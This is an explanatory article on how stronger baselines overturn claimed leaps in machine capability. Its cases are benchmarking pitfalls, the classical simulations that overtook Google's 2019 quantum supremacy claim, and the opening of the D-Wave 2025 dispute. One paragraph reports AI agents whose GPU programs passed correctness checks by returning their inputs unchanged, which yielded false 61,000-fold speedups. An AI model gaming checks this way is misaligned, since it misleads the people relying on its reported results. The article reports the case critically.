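# How stronger baselines overturn claimed leaps in machine capability

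## What a baseline is and how it sets the size of a gap

A baseline is the method, system or group of people that researchers compare a new system against. Claims of a leap in machine capability nearly always rely on one. A company may report that its quantum computer beats a supercomputer by a huge factor, or that its AI model outscores doctors on a diagnosis test. The headline gap is the difference or ratio given in the original announcement. It depends on the performance of both the new system and the baseline, but readers usually hear much more about the new system.

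A weak baseline performs clearly worse than the best available alternative would under the same conditions, so it makes the gap look larger than it is. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results* (Bailey, 1991) satirically advised scientists with parallel computers to leave the code on the rival Cray supercomputer unoptimized, or to compare against an old program on an obsolete machine. *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations* (Bailey, 2009) gave real examples from peer-reviewed papers. One paper, on a defense application, had a plot in which a parallel machine seemed far ahead of a conventional single-processor one. In the raw figures, the conventional machine was faster at five of the six problem sizes, even with unoptimized code. It was slower only at the largest size, where its time was extrapolated from a smaller run.

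Papers still report methods at scores below those already published. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract results from 885 papers on machine learning for networks of linked items. In 67.1% of the papers analyzed, at least one method appeared with a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because the extraction can mix up results from different test protocols. The shortfalls were often large. In 38.5% of the cases measured, using the better published score closed at least half the gap between the method's reported score and the best result on that dataset.

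### Speedup as a ratio

When the claim is about speed, the gap is a speedup, which is the time or computation the baseline needs divided by what the new system needs for the same task at the same quality. A speedup above 1 favors the new system. Because it is a ratio, a tenfold speedup becomes hundredfold if either the new system gets ten times faster or the baseline gets ten times slower.

The condition about quality matters because many programs give better answers when they run for longer. *How NOT to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results* (McGeoch, 2024) compares two imaginary solvers. One finds the correct answer 60% of the time and takes a second per attempt, while the other finds it 10% of the time and takes a millisecond. The slow solver's success rate is six times higher, but the fast one finds the answer in about ten milliseconds on average, long before the slow one finishes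 a single attempt.

Baselines also vary with tuning, the search for the settings that make a method perform best. Many of these settings are hyperparameters, which someone chooses before training or running the method, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network.

A baseline's settings and accuracy can together greatly change the size of a gap. In an invented example, a new method solves an engineering problem in 10 seconds, while the baseline takes 1,000 seconds on its default settings. Tuning cuts the baseline's time to 40 seconds. The tuned baseline also computes a more accurate answer than the new method does, and if it stops at the new method's accuracy, it takes only 12 seconds.

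| Comparison | Baseline | New method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 |
| After tuning the baseline | 40 s | 10 s | 4 |
| After also requiring equal accuracy | 12 s | 10 s | 1.2 |

Every timing in the table is accurate, but the headline ratio of 100 is the product of three factors, 25 × 3.33 × 1.2. Tuning accounts for the 25 (1,000 divided by 40), the unequal task for the 3.33 (40 divided by 12), and the real improvement for the remaining 1.2.

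Logarithms turn the product of such factors into a sum, so each factor can be expressed as a share of the whole. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (Han and Qu, 2026) defines a factor's share as ln(factor) / ln(overall speedup). In the invented example, tuning accounts for 70%, the unequal task for 26% and the real improvement for 4%. The split between the first two depends on the order of the corrections. If relaxing the accuracy first had cut the untuned baseline only from 1,000 seconds to 500, the unequal task would account for a factor of 2 and tuning for about 42. The real improvement is a factor of 1.2 in either order, so it is the number to look for.

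Han and Qu applied their formula to software that runs a language model. Replacing the whole software stack made it 10.62 times faster in a single run and 2.58 times faster under matched conditions. To split the 2.58 speedup into parts, they added an intermediate setup with the new serving software but without the compressed model weights and the specialized code that goes with them. The serving software contributed a factor of 1.90, and the compressed weights and specialized code contributed 1.36. They attributed the remaining factor of about 4 between 2.58 and 10.62 to differences in how the two setups grouped requests and picked words.

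*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a real case similar to the invented example. Topology optimization decides where to put material in a part, for example to make it as stiff as possible. The published timings for one AI design generator, Optimize Any Topology, imply a speedup of 134 over conventional code. Yang and Wang ran both programs on one workstation and measured a speedup of 78.6. It fell to 18.6 when they used an efficient implementation of the same conventional algorithm, and to 3.47 when they also stopped that code as soon as its design was as stiff as the AI's. They picked the stopping point after the runs, which gives the conventional code its best case, so 3.47 if anything understates the AI method's speedup.

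Gaps do not always shrink this much. Yang and Wang tested seven other methods. One, a graph-based optimizer, was slower than conventional code on all six two-dimensional problems when the designs had to be equally stiff. Of the other six methods, two kept their advantage, one lost part of it, one fell behind, and two allowed no fair comparison.

### One processor core against 128

The best-known early case comes from "big data" systems, which spread a computation over many processor cores, often in many machines. Their designers often reported scalability, meaning how much faster a system gets as it gains cores. In 2015 McSherry, Isard and Murray argued in *Scalability! But at what COST?* that a system can scale well because it is wasteful, as long as the wasted work also divides neatly among the cores. They proposed a different measure, COST, the Configuration that Outperforms a Single Thread.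 A system's COST is "the hardware configuration required before the platform outperforms a competent single-threaded implementation," which is a program that runs one step at a time on one core.

"Scalability! But at what COST?" compared published running times for several systems with those of simple single-threaded programs doing the same tasks on a high-end 2014 laptop. One task was finding connected components, which means sorting the members of a network into groups so that two members share a group if a chain of links joins them. The test networks were a Twitter graph with about 1.5 billion links and a graph of British web pages with about 3.7 billion.

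The big systems used label propagation. Each member starts with its own number, then repeatedly takes the lowest number among its own and its neighbors'. When the numbers stop changing, members with the same number are in the same connected group.

| System | Cores | Twitter | British web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 1,784 s | 8,000 s or more |
| Giraph | 128 | 200 s | 8,000 s or more |
| GraphLab | 128 | 242 s | 714 s |
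| GraphX | 128 | 251 s | 800 s |
| Single thread, label propagation | 1 | 153 s | 417 s |
| Single thread, union-find | 1 | 15 s | 30 s |

One core was faster than 128 cores running the same algorithm. McSherry and colleagues then switched to a better algorithm, union-find, which reads each link once and merges the groups at its two ends. This made the single thread at least ten times faster than before, and 16 to 24 times faster than GraphLab. The big systems tended to use label propagation because it fits a style of programming in which a small calculation runs separately for each member of the network. Programs written this way are easy to spread over many machines, but label propagation does far more work than the problem needs.

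The results were closer on PageRank, which scores members of a network by the links pointing to them. GraphLab took 249 seconds on the Twitter graph, and the plain single thread took 300. Storing the links in an order that suits the processor's memory, and keeping the data in memory instead of on disk, cut the single thread's time to 110 seconds. That excludes the 179 seconds spent reordering the links. Including them brings the total to 289 seconds, which is slower than GraphLab, although a full comparison would also count the time GraphLab spends dividing up the graph. Without the reordering time, the COST on this problem was 16 cores for a system named Naiad and 512 for GraphLab. GraphX had an unbounded COST because none of its published configurations beat the single thread.

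McSherry and colleagues concede that their comparisons are "neither perfect nor always fair." A distributed system may be built to keep running when machines fail, or to work with other software, and a laptop program does neither. *Experimental Analysis of Distributed Graph Systems* (2018) repeated the test with newer systems on 16 machines. The best of them beat a single thread in most cases, by two to three times on PageRank, which is a modest gain for 16 machines. Memory is another reason to use a cluster. One connectivity job took 112 gigabytes on a single thread, four times what each machine in the cluster had. Few researchers adopted the single-thread comparison, even though it takes little effort to compute. *SoK* (2024), a survey of graph benchmarks, found only a handful of papers that reported one.

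### How a baseline gets stronger

A baseline can improve through better settings, a better algorithm, better hardware or a corrected measurement.

A baseline's settings are the easiest part to get wrong, because researchers know their own system much better than a rival's. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, Heiser suspects that this happened to Heiser's own open-source system in a published comparison. The default release had a debugging option switched on, and turning it off makes the system much faster. McGeoch gives the usual rule for a fair test, which is to run every solver on its default settings or give every solver equal tuning effort. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) likewise recommends giving the baseline the same attention as the new method. Even a tuned baseline may still have room to improve. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well'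 Dataset* (2026) reports better scores for several physics-simulating networks after tuning, but warns against using those scores as targets, because a training run that stops while its error is still falling has not reached the network's limit.

Union-find is one example of a better algorithm. Better algorithms also overturned Google's 2019 estimate that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its quantum chip. Sometimes researchers compare a new method with an old standard and ignore a better one that has already been published. In Heiser's example, one paper improves on the old standard by 20%. A later paper improves on the same standard by 22%, and its authors claim the full 22% even though the real advance is about 2%.

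Hardware made much of the difference for the graph-based optimizer that Yang and Wang tested. They moved the conventional code onto a graphics processor, and this efficient version cut the speedup by up to 20-fold. They used only components other researchers had published before the AI method appeared, so its authors could have made the same comparison. By contrast, if a baseline improves only because faster chips came out years later, the original gap was real at the time.

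Correcting a measurement changes the figure recorded for a baseline but not the baseline itself. McGeoch describes a paper that compared a quantum computer with a machine from D-Wave, a rival maker, using someone else's published data. The paper gave the D-Wave machine's requirement as 1.3 million samples per problem, which was actually the size of the whole dataset. The machine needed about 500 samples and half a second. With the right number, the claimed lead reversed. McGeoch used to work at D-Wave and the correction came from D-Wave authors, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the mistake is a plain misreading of a number.

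Even with equal settings and hardware, one side may use more resources than the other. A budget-matched comparison gives both sides the same amount of computing, money or time, or the same number of attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) applies this to Self-Refine and Reflexion, two techniques in which a language model criticizes its own answer and tries again. Both use extra text for the rereading and rewriting. When the baseline was allowed the same amount of text to answer the question several times, it beat both techniques on models from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

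### False measurements and poor rivals

A gap can be inflated because the measurement is false, or because a true measurement uses a weak baseline. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) reports both kinds of inflation among small programs that AI agents wrote for graphics processors. Two of the programs recorded speedups of 61,000 times. They were supposed to apply functions that change negative numbers and leave positive ones alone, but all the test inputs were positive. The speedups are false because the programs passed the correctness check by returning the input unchanged, without applying the functions.

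Chen's best genuine program was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft and 2.03 times as fast as the version the agent had started improving from. Both numbers are true, and the 10.6 misleads only if a reader takes it for the agent's contribution. Checking the new system's output can expose a false measurement, which should be discarded, but when a true measurement was made against a weak baseline, the remedy is to build or find a stronger baseline and rerun the comparison. Chen's benchmark sends any speedup above 10 to a human reviewer. This caught both the 61,000-fold speedups and the 10.6-fold one, but a program 9 times as fast as the same naive draft would have passed without review.

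## Google's 2019 quantum supremacy claim and the tensor-network simulations

In October 2019, Google's *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* reported that the company's quantum chip, Sycamore, had taken 200 seconds to do a computation that would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. The claimed speedup was a factor of about 1.5 billion. Quantum supremacy means that a quantum computer can do something no classical computer can do in a feasible time. Google measured the 200 seconds but extrapolated the 10,000 years, because nobody had run the full computation on a supercomputer.

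### Random circuit sampling and fidelity

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability of reading that value when someone measures the qubit. A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every string of n bits, or 2^n in all, which is about 9 × 10^15 for the 53 qubits Google used. Operations called gates change the amplitudes, usually acting on one or two qubits at a time. A two-qubit gate can entangle its qubits, which means that neither has its own pair of amplitudes any more.

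In random circuit sampling, a program draws a sequence of gates at random. The quantum computer applies them, measures every qubit and returns one string of bits, then repeats the same circuit many times. Google's hardest circuits had 20 cycles, each with a layer of one-qubit gates and a layer of two-qubit gates between neighbors on the chip. A perfect machine would produce some strings more often than others, in a pattern that depends on the circuit, and the classical computer has to produce strings that follow the same pattern. The task has almost no practical use, but physicists chose it because it suits a small, noisy quantum chip and is very hard for a classical computer.

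Noise blurs the pattern, and fidelity measures how much of the intended quantum state survives, from 1 for a perfect state down to 0. Fidelity shrinks roughly as (1 − ε)^(nd), where ε is the error rate per qubit per cycle, n is the number of qubits and d is the number of cycles. Sycamore's fidelity at 20 cycles was about 0.002, roughly as if one string in 500 came from a perfect machine and the rest from coin flips.

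Google estimated fidelity with a score called the linear cross-entropy benchmark, or XEB:

XEB = 2^n × (average of p(x) over the sampled strings) − 1

p(x) is the probability that a perfect machine would give string x for that circuit. Strings chosen by coin flips score 0 on average, because their average p(x) is 1/2^n. A perfect machine scores about 1, because it produces likely strings more often. Calculating p(x) is itself the hard classical problem, so Google computed the score on easier circuits and extrapolated to the hardest ones. According to Hangleiter's *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026), other researchers have since calculated the score for the 2019 samples and confirmed Google's figure within its error bars.

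### Where the 10,000 years came from

Google's estimate assumed the Schrödinger-Feynman algorithm, which combines two simulation methods. A Schrödinger simulation stores every amplitude and updates them gate by gate, which takes too much memory at 53 qubits. A Feynman simulation adds up the contributions of separate paths through the circuit, which takes little memory but far too many steps. The hybrid cuts the chip in half, stores the amplitudes of each half, and sums over paths only for the gates that cross the cut.

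Google AI Quantum's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) shows how Google estimated the classical simulation time. In the 20-cycle circuit, 35 gates crossed the cut. Most of them split into four terms each, giving 4^31 × 2^4 paths in total. Google divided the work into 4^30 jobs and timed the first 1,000, which took 246 seconds each on average. It then multiplied the total time for all the jobs by 0.002, because adding up 0.2% of the paths gives a fidelity of about 0.2%. The result was 1.6 × 10^14 core-hours, or on the order of 10,000 years on a million processor cores. By the same method, a 12-cycle circuit would take two hours and an 18-cycle circuit 175 years.

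Google's estimate already allowed for the chip's low fidelity. The weak part of the baseline was the algorithm. In its supplement, Google considered tensor-network programs but judged them impractical for circuits of 16 or more cycles, partly because their running time grew with the number of samples, while the hybrid's did not. Google also described a trick, which it had not implemented, that would have made the hybrid 16 times faster and by itself cut the 10,000 years to about 600.

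Google's team expected its quantum processor's lead over classical computers to shrink. Brooks Foxen, a graduate student in the group, said so in Signal Integrity Journal's *Achieving Quantum Supremacy*, but he thought a factor of 1.5 billion was large enough to allow for that.

### A tensor network for two qubits

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index and a table has two. In a tensor network for a quantum circuit, each gate is an array, and each wire between two gates is an index that their arrays share, called a link. A program contracts a link by multiplying the matching entries of the two arrays and adding up the products over all values of the shared index, which merges the two arrays into one. After the last contraction, only the amplitudes remain.

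Take two qubits that both start at 0. A Hadamard gate puts the first into an equal mix of 0 and 1, and a controlled-NOT gate then flips the second qubit if the first is 1. The network has four arrays:

- Each starting qubit is the list (1, 0).
- The Hadamard gate is a 2 × 2 table with rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707).
- The controlled-NOT gate has four indices, two for the qubits going in and two for the qubits coming out. That makes 16 entries, of which four are 1 and the rest 0.

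Contracting the first qubit with the Hadamard gate takes 4 multiplications and gives (0.707, 0.707). Contracting that list with the controlled-NOT array takes 16 more and leaves an array of 8 entries. Contracting the second qubit takes another 8 and leaves the four amplitudes, which are 0.707 for 00 and 11 and 0 for 01 and 10. A measurement therefore gives 00 or 11, each half the time.

The order of contraction affects how much computation and memory are needed, but not the answer. Merging the two gates first takes 32 multiplications and creates an array of 16 entries. The remaining steps take 24, so the total is 56 instead of 28. An array with w open two-valued indices has 2^w entries, so an order whose largest array has ten more open indices needs about a thousand times the memory. Finding the best order is a hard computational problem, and much of the progress after 2019 came from better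 ways to search for a good one.

Slicing deals with arrays that are still too large for memory. The program picks a link, fixes its value to 0, contracts everything else, then does the same with the value 1 and adds the two results. In the example, if the program slices the link between the two gates to compute the amplitude of 11, the slice for 0 contributes nothing and the slice for 1 contributes 0.707. Each slice handles an array half the size, and different processors can work on different slices without communicating. But slicing k links creates 2^k jobs, which repeat some of each other's work.

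Slicing also lets a simulator match the low fidelity of a noisy chip. In a random circuit the slices contribute about equally, so adding up only 1% of them produces a state with a fidelity of about 1% and takes about 1% of the full computation.

### Bond dimension and matrix product states

A link's bond dimension is the number of values the link can take. An ordinary qubit wire has a bond dimension of 2. Larger bond dimensions appear when a program merges wires or compresses a quantum state into a network.

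The simplest compressed form is a matrix product state, a chain with one array per qubit and a link between each pair of neighbors. For n qubits and links of bond dimension χ, the chain needs at most 2nχ² numbers instead of 2^n amplitudes. With 53 qubits and χ = 1,000, that is about 100 million numbers instead of 9 × 10^15.

The required χ depends on entanglement. Qubits with no entanglement need only χ = 1, and the two-qubit state above needs χ = 2. An exact description of a typical random 53-qubit state needs χ = 2^26, about 67 million, at the middle of the chain, so the compression saves nothing. A program can cap χ by dropping the smallest terms, which lowers fidelity. Capping works well when entanglement stays low.

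Random circuits are close to the worst case for compressed tensor networks. Google's team tried one kind, matrix product states, on its newer circuits and reported in *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (Morvan, Villalonga and colleagues, 2023) that no supercomputer at the time had enough memory to reach the chip's fidelity that way. Direct contraction with slicing did better. Compressed networks matter more in the dispute over D-Wave's 2025 claim, where some researchers used belief propagation to contract them approximately.

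### The classical responses in order

IBM replied within the month. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, proposed storing all 2^53 amplitudes on the disks of Summit, the supercomputer Google had used in its estimate. They calculated a running time of two and a half days from published performance figures and early internal benchmarks, but wrote that they "did not carry out these computations". The simulation would have produced every amplitude at high fidelity, which is more than Google's task required. Each extra qubit doubles the storage needed, which limits the number of qubits the method can simulate.

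The next estimate came from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noticed that a single chain of contractions, which they named the stem, accounts for nearly all the computation. They optimized the contraction order and the slicing along the stem. They then timed some of the resulting jobs on machines comparable to Summit's and extrapolated that a million samples at 0.2% fidelity would take less than 20 days. This extrapolation is much safer than IBM's because the jobs are nearly identical and don't need to communicate with each other.

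The remaining obstacle, which Google had pointed out, was that the amount of computation grew with the number of samples. Alibaba planned to contract the network about 2,000 times to get 2,000 perfect strings, then pad them with 998,000 random ones. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, found a way to reuse computation across strings. They fixed the output bits of 32 of the 53 qubits to 0 and split the network into a large "head" containing those qubits, which needs contracting only once, and a small "tail" containing the other 21. With 60 graphics processors (GPUs), they calculated exact probabilities for all 2^21 strings of this form, about two million, in five days. This took fewer operations than Alibaba's method needed for 64 strings.

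That run simulated Sycamore's actual circuit, but the task was different because the simulated strings all share 32 bits, while Sycamore's are independent of one another. The full set had an XEB of about −0.001. Pan and Zhang then kept the million most probable strings, which raised the XEB to 0.739, hundreds of times Sycamore's. Another team later produced a million correlated samples in 304 seconds on China's Sunway supercomputer. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor-network methods, mentions later projections of 60.4 seconds.

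Pan, Chen and Zhang closed this gap in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021; journal publication 2022). They reduced the computation the network required by breaking eight links, which removed four two-qubit gates. Each broken link halves the fidelity, and these breaks and a few smaller approximations left an estimated fidelity of 0.37%, nearly twice Sycamore's. They then calculated amplitudes for about a million independent groups of 64 strings and drew one string from each group. The run took 15 hours on 512 GPUs. It was the first time a classical computer had done what Sycamore did, with independent samples at equal or better fidelity. They estimated that a larger machine would take "a few dozens of seconds". According to Morvan and colleagues, researchers at Huawei also did the task with a similar amount of computation, using the method in Kalachev, Panteleev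 and colleagues' *Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity* (2021).

By 2023 Google itself put the time for a classical simulation at about six seconds for a million samples. Morvan and colleagues calculated this for Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, assuming the program would use 20% of the machine's peak speed, but nobody ran the program.

The first full run to beat Sycamore's time came a year later. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, used 1,432 GPUs to produce three million independent samples in 86.4 seconds, against 600 seconds for the chip. They matched Sycamore's XEB of 0.002 but not its fidelity. They contracted only 0.03% of the slices, estimated probabilities for about a thousand times as many strings as they needed, and kept the most likely ones. In theory, keeping one string in 1,024 multiplies the XEB by ln(1,024),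 or about 6.9, which raises 0.03% to 0.2%. The fidelity of the underlying state was 0.018%, less than a tenth of Sycamore's. Their run used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, more than the 4.3 they give for Sycamore, which counts cooling water, although they say they also refute Google's claim on energy.

Xun Gao and colleagues ran an even faster simulation by cutting the circuit into two independent parts. It finished in 0.6 seconds, but its XEB score was 0.000185, about a tenth of Sycamore's.

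| Response | Run or estimated | Hardware | Time | Same task as Sycamore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Estimated | A million cores | 10,000 years | Yes |
| Pednault and colleagues, 2019 | Estimated | Summit with disks | 2.5 days | More than the task: all amplitudes, high fidelity |
| Huang and colleagues, 2020 | Estimated from timed jobs | Summit-like cluster | Under 20 days | Yes |
| Pan and Zhang, 2021 | Run | 60 GPUs | 5 days | No, correlated strings |
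| Sunway team | Run | Sunway | 304 s | No, correlated strings |
| Pan and colleagues, 2021 | Run | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | Yes, fidelity 0.37% |
| Gao and colleagues | Run | Not compared here | 0.6 s | No, XEB too low |
| Morvan and colleagues, 2023 | Estimated | Frontier | 6 s | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Run | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 s for 3 million | Same XEB, lower fidelity |

Faster chips explain only a small part of the change. The 15-hour run used 512 V100 GPUs, the same model as the 27,648 in Summit. If the job had spread perfectly over all of Summit, it would have taken about 1,000 seconds, and about half that at Sycamore's lower fidelity. With the 2021 algorithm on 2019 hardware, Sycamore would therefore have been roughly three to five times faster. Google's mistake was to present the running time of one program as the time a supercomputer would need, though nobody had the 2021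 algorithm at the time. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), a paper by critics of the experiment, credits the later algorithms with an improvement of ten orders of magnitude.

### Google's reply with larger circuits

Google accepted the improvements and built harder circuits. Morvan and colleagues ran one experiment with 70 qubits and 24 cycles and another with 67 qubits and 32 cycles. They applied the best tensor-network methods, with some improvements of their own, to these and earlier experiments.

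| Experiment | Qubits | Cycles | Google's 2023 estimate for a million samples on Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 2019 | 53 | 20 | 6 seconds |
| Zuchongzhi, 2021 | 56 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| Zuchongzhi, later circuit | 60 | 24 | 40 days |
| Sycamore, 70 qubits | 70 | 24 | 50 years |
| Sycamore, 67 qubits | 67 | 32 | 12 years using all disks, about 10,000 years or more using only main memory |

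*Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reported that Zuchongzhi, a chip from the University of Science and Technology of China, took 1.2 hours on a sampling task that would take the best supercomputer at least eight years. Two years later, Google estimated that classical simulation of the same circuits would take 20 minutes per million samples. The chip had collected about 19 million samples in its 1.2 hours, or a million roughly every four minutes, so its lead had shrunk from a factor of tens of thousands to about five.

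The 67-qubit circuit is so deep that its slices no longer fit on a single GPU. Google therefore assumed that the supercomputer could pool its memory and move data without slowing the computation. That assumption favors the classical side, so the 12-year estimate is probably too low for this family of methods. But the estimate comes from the company that built the chip, and a new algorithm could still lower it, as has happened before.

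Morvan and colleagues also asked when cheap tricks like cutting the circuit in two can work. In a simplified model, two halves of a chip share one gate every T cycles. If F is the fidelity kept per cycle, then after d cycles

XEB ≈ 2 × (1/4)^(d/T) × F^(d/2) + F^d

The first term comes from each half of the chip contributing to the score on its own, which a classical program can imitate by simulating the halves separately. The second term is the fidelity of the whole chip. When the chip makes few errors, the second term dominates, so XEB tracks fidelity and simulating the halves separately fails. When it makes many errors, the first term dominates, and XEB stays high even though the fidelity has collapsed. The two terms shrink at the same rate when the chip makes (4/T) × ln 2 errors per cycle, and in a very deep circuit the change in which term dominates becomes a sharp phase transition.

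For real two-dimensional chips, the team put the threshold at at least 0.47 errors per cycle, and both new experiments were well below it. Hangleiter said the 2019 experiment was right at the boundary.

### Random circuit sampling in late 2026

Several larger experiments have followed. The Chinese team reached 83 qubits. Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions instead of superconducting circuits, ran 56 qubits and then 98. Its machines make far fewer errors, with a fidelity of around 10%, compared with about 0.1% for the superconducting chips. As of September 2026, Hangleiter knew of only one random circuit sampling experiment, the one from 2019, that anyone had simulated at full size and quality. The 2021 Zuchongzhi experiment looked feasible to simulate.

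Hangleiter argues that these experiments have achieved quantum advantage, but found in an informal poll that fewer than half of the field's researchers agree. Many had dismissed the whole idea when the 2019 result was overturned and had not followed the later experiments.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the task. If the task is to reach a certain XEB, a classical program may do it without approximating the correct quantum state. The scores of the best fast programs of this kind fall as e^(−κd) with the number of cycles d, where κ is between 0.4 and 0.5 for circuits like Google's. The corresponding rate for the chips is between 0.2 and 0.4. At 20 cycles, a program with a rate of 0.45 would have an XEB of about 0.0001, and a chip with a rate of 0.3 would have one of about 0.0025. The chips score higher, but a modest improvement in the programs could change that.

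Hangleiter prefers to define the task by fidelity. The computer must sample from a state that has at least a given fidelity and that someone could measure in any of several ways chosen afterwards. The last condition is needed because some states have a fidelity of about 79% and still give uniformly random bits when measured in the usual way. By this standard Pan and colleagues matched Sycamore, and shortcuts that only produce a high XEB do not count. Hangleiter concedes that nobody stated the task this way in 2019, when Google's criterion was a high XEB. Changing the definition after the fact deserves some suspicion, but the new one is harder to cheat, and classical simulation of the 2019 experiment still meets it.

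Two weaknesses remain. First, nobody can calculate the XEB of the largest experiments, so their fidelity is estimated from smaller or simpler circuits, from related quantities that are easier to calculate, and from tests that run a circuit forwards and then backwards. Google's Quantum Echoes experiment used a different task, partly so that another quantum computer could check the result. Second, an efficient classical algorithm exists if the error rate per gate stays constant as circuits grow, so the advantage lasts only while error rates keep falling, through better engineering or error correction.

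### What frozen-tree sampling reproduces

In July 2026, *Frozen-Tree Sampling Refutes Quantum Advantage of Random Circuit Sampling* (Oh, 2026) claimed to overturn all of these experiments. It gives a program that generates ten million strings for 1,000 qubits in a few seconds on a modest graphics processor.

The program relies on the known fact that the probabilities of the 2^n strings in a random quantum state follow the flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every way of dividing a total of 1 among the strings is equally likely. A program can create such a division one bit at a time by moving down a tree. At each branching point, it draws a random value for the probability that the next bit is 0 and keeps that value for later samples. These values are almost exactly 1/2 near the top of the tree and vary widely near the bottom. In Oh's four-bit example, the string 0100 gets the probability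 0.53 × 0.57 × 0.66 × 0.99, or about 0.197. Each sample takes only n steps.

The strings have the statistics of a typical random state, but the program never reads a circuit, so its probabilities are unrelated to those of the circuit that a quantum chip has to run. If a tester draws a circuit and computes the XEB of the program's strings, the expected score is 0, the same as for coin flips and below Sycamore's 0.002. Oh lists XEB among the statistics that the program reproduces, but this holds only if the tester scores the strings against the tree's own probabilities.

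At Sycamore's size, the output is practically indistinguishable from coin flips. A million samples drawn from 9 × 10^15 possible strings share only the top 20 or so levels of the tree, where every ratio is within about a hundred-thousandth of 1/2. Below that, nearly every branching point gets a single visit, and a single draw from a symmetric random ratio is a fair coin flip. Oh's comparison with Sycamore data used 14 qubits, which any laptop can simulate exactly.

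Oh acknowledges that the tree's probabilities differ from the circuit's, and that any remaining advantage must lie in getting from a given circuit to its amplitudes. That step is the task in every experiment described here, so the program does not refute them. It does rule out some weaker evidence of quantum advantage, such as a histogram that has the right shape but has not been checked against the circuit. Oh also plans a companion paper with a quantum circuit built to match a frozen tree. That circuit would be easy to sample classically, but the programmer would choose it to suit the program, whereas in the experiments a random draw fixes the circuit first.

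## D-Wave's 2025 supremacy claim and the laptop simulations

In March 2025 the Canadian company D-Wave claimed quantum supremacy in simulating the behavior of disordered magnets, a problem that, unlike Google's sampling task, interests physicists in its own right. King, Raymond and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* that D-Wave's processor finished the hardest simulations in minutes. They estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match the processor's accuracy with matrix product states, the chain-shaped tensor networks that had also failed on Google's circuits.

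Five days before D-Wave's paper appeared in *Science*, a group led by Joseph Tindall at the Flatiron Institute in New York posted simulations of part of the same problem. Tindall had run many of the first simulations on a laptop.

### Quantum annealing and the magnet problem

D-Wave's machine is a quantum annealer, which handles a narrower range of problems than a programmable chip like Sycamore. Each qubit acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, that reads up (+1) or down (−1) when measured. Adjustable couplings link pairs of spins. The coupling J_ij between spins s_i and s_j adds J_ij × s_i × s_j to the energy, so a negative coupling favors spins that point the same way and a positive one favors opposite spins. Random couplings conflict. If all three couplings in a triangle are positive, for example, no arrangement satisfies all of them. Physicists call a magnet with random couplings a spin glass.

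The annealer also applies a transverse field, which pushes every qubit toward an equal mix of up and down. During a run, the field fades while the couplings strengthen:

H(t) = Γ(t/t_a) × (field term) + K(t/t_a) × (coupling term)

H is the operator for the total energy, and t_a is the length of the run. Γ starts large and falls toward zero, while K starts near zero and grows. A very slow run ends in the lowest-energy arrangement, which can encode the solution to an optimization problem. D-Wave's runs were fast, mostly 7 to 40 nanoseconds. At that speed, the magnet enters its spin-glass phase too quickly to settle and ends in a quantum state spread over many arrangements. The task is to produce arrangements with the right probabilities, and the annealer produces at least 1,000 a second.

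D-Wave's team arranged the spins in several patterns. Each spin has up to four neighbors in the square lattice, which is a sheet rolled into a cylinder, and in the diamond lattice, which is three-dimensional. In the cubic lattice, each site holds a tightly coupled pair of spins and has six neighbors. In the biclique, every site in one group links to every site in another, so no site is far from any other. Physicists call this arrangement infinite-dimensional. The couplings were either "high-precision", drawn evenly from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/128, or "low-precision", meaning exactly −1 or 1. Low-precision couplings are stronger on average, so correlations spread faster.

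The main measure of accuracy uses the correlation c_ij, the average of s_i × s_j over many measurements. With c̃_ij as the true value, the error is

ε = √( Σ(c_ij − c̃_ij)² / Σ c̃_ij² )

If two pairs of spins have true correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, and a simulation gives 0.75 and 0.65, the error is √(0.005/1), or about 7%.

Nobody can calculate the true values for the largest magnets, so D-Wave's team checked the machine's results for them against a scaling law. The law predicts that results for different sizes fall on one curve when the run time is divided by L^μ, where L is the side length and μ is a known exponent for each type of lattice. The team tested this with the Binder cumulant, a statistic that combines averages over groups of two and four spins, and found exponents close to the published ones. This is good evidence that the machine follows the right physics at large sizes, though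 weaker than a check of individual correlations.

### Why the million years depends on matrix product states

Each link in a matrix product state has to carry all the entanglement between the spins on its two sides. In these magnets, that entanglement grows with the size of the boundary between them, a pattern called the area law. Cutting a chain of spins in half breaks one coupling, however long the chain is, so a modest bond dimension is enough. Cutting an L × L sheet in half breaks about L couplings, and cutting a cube breaks about L², and the bond dimension has to grow exponentially with that number.

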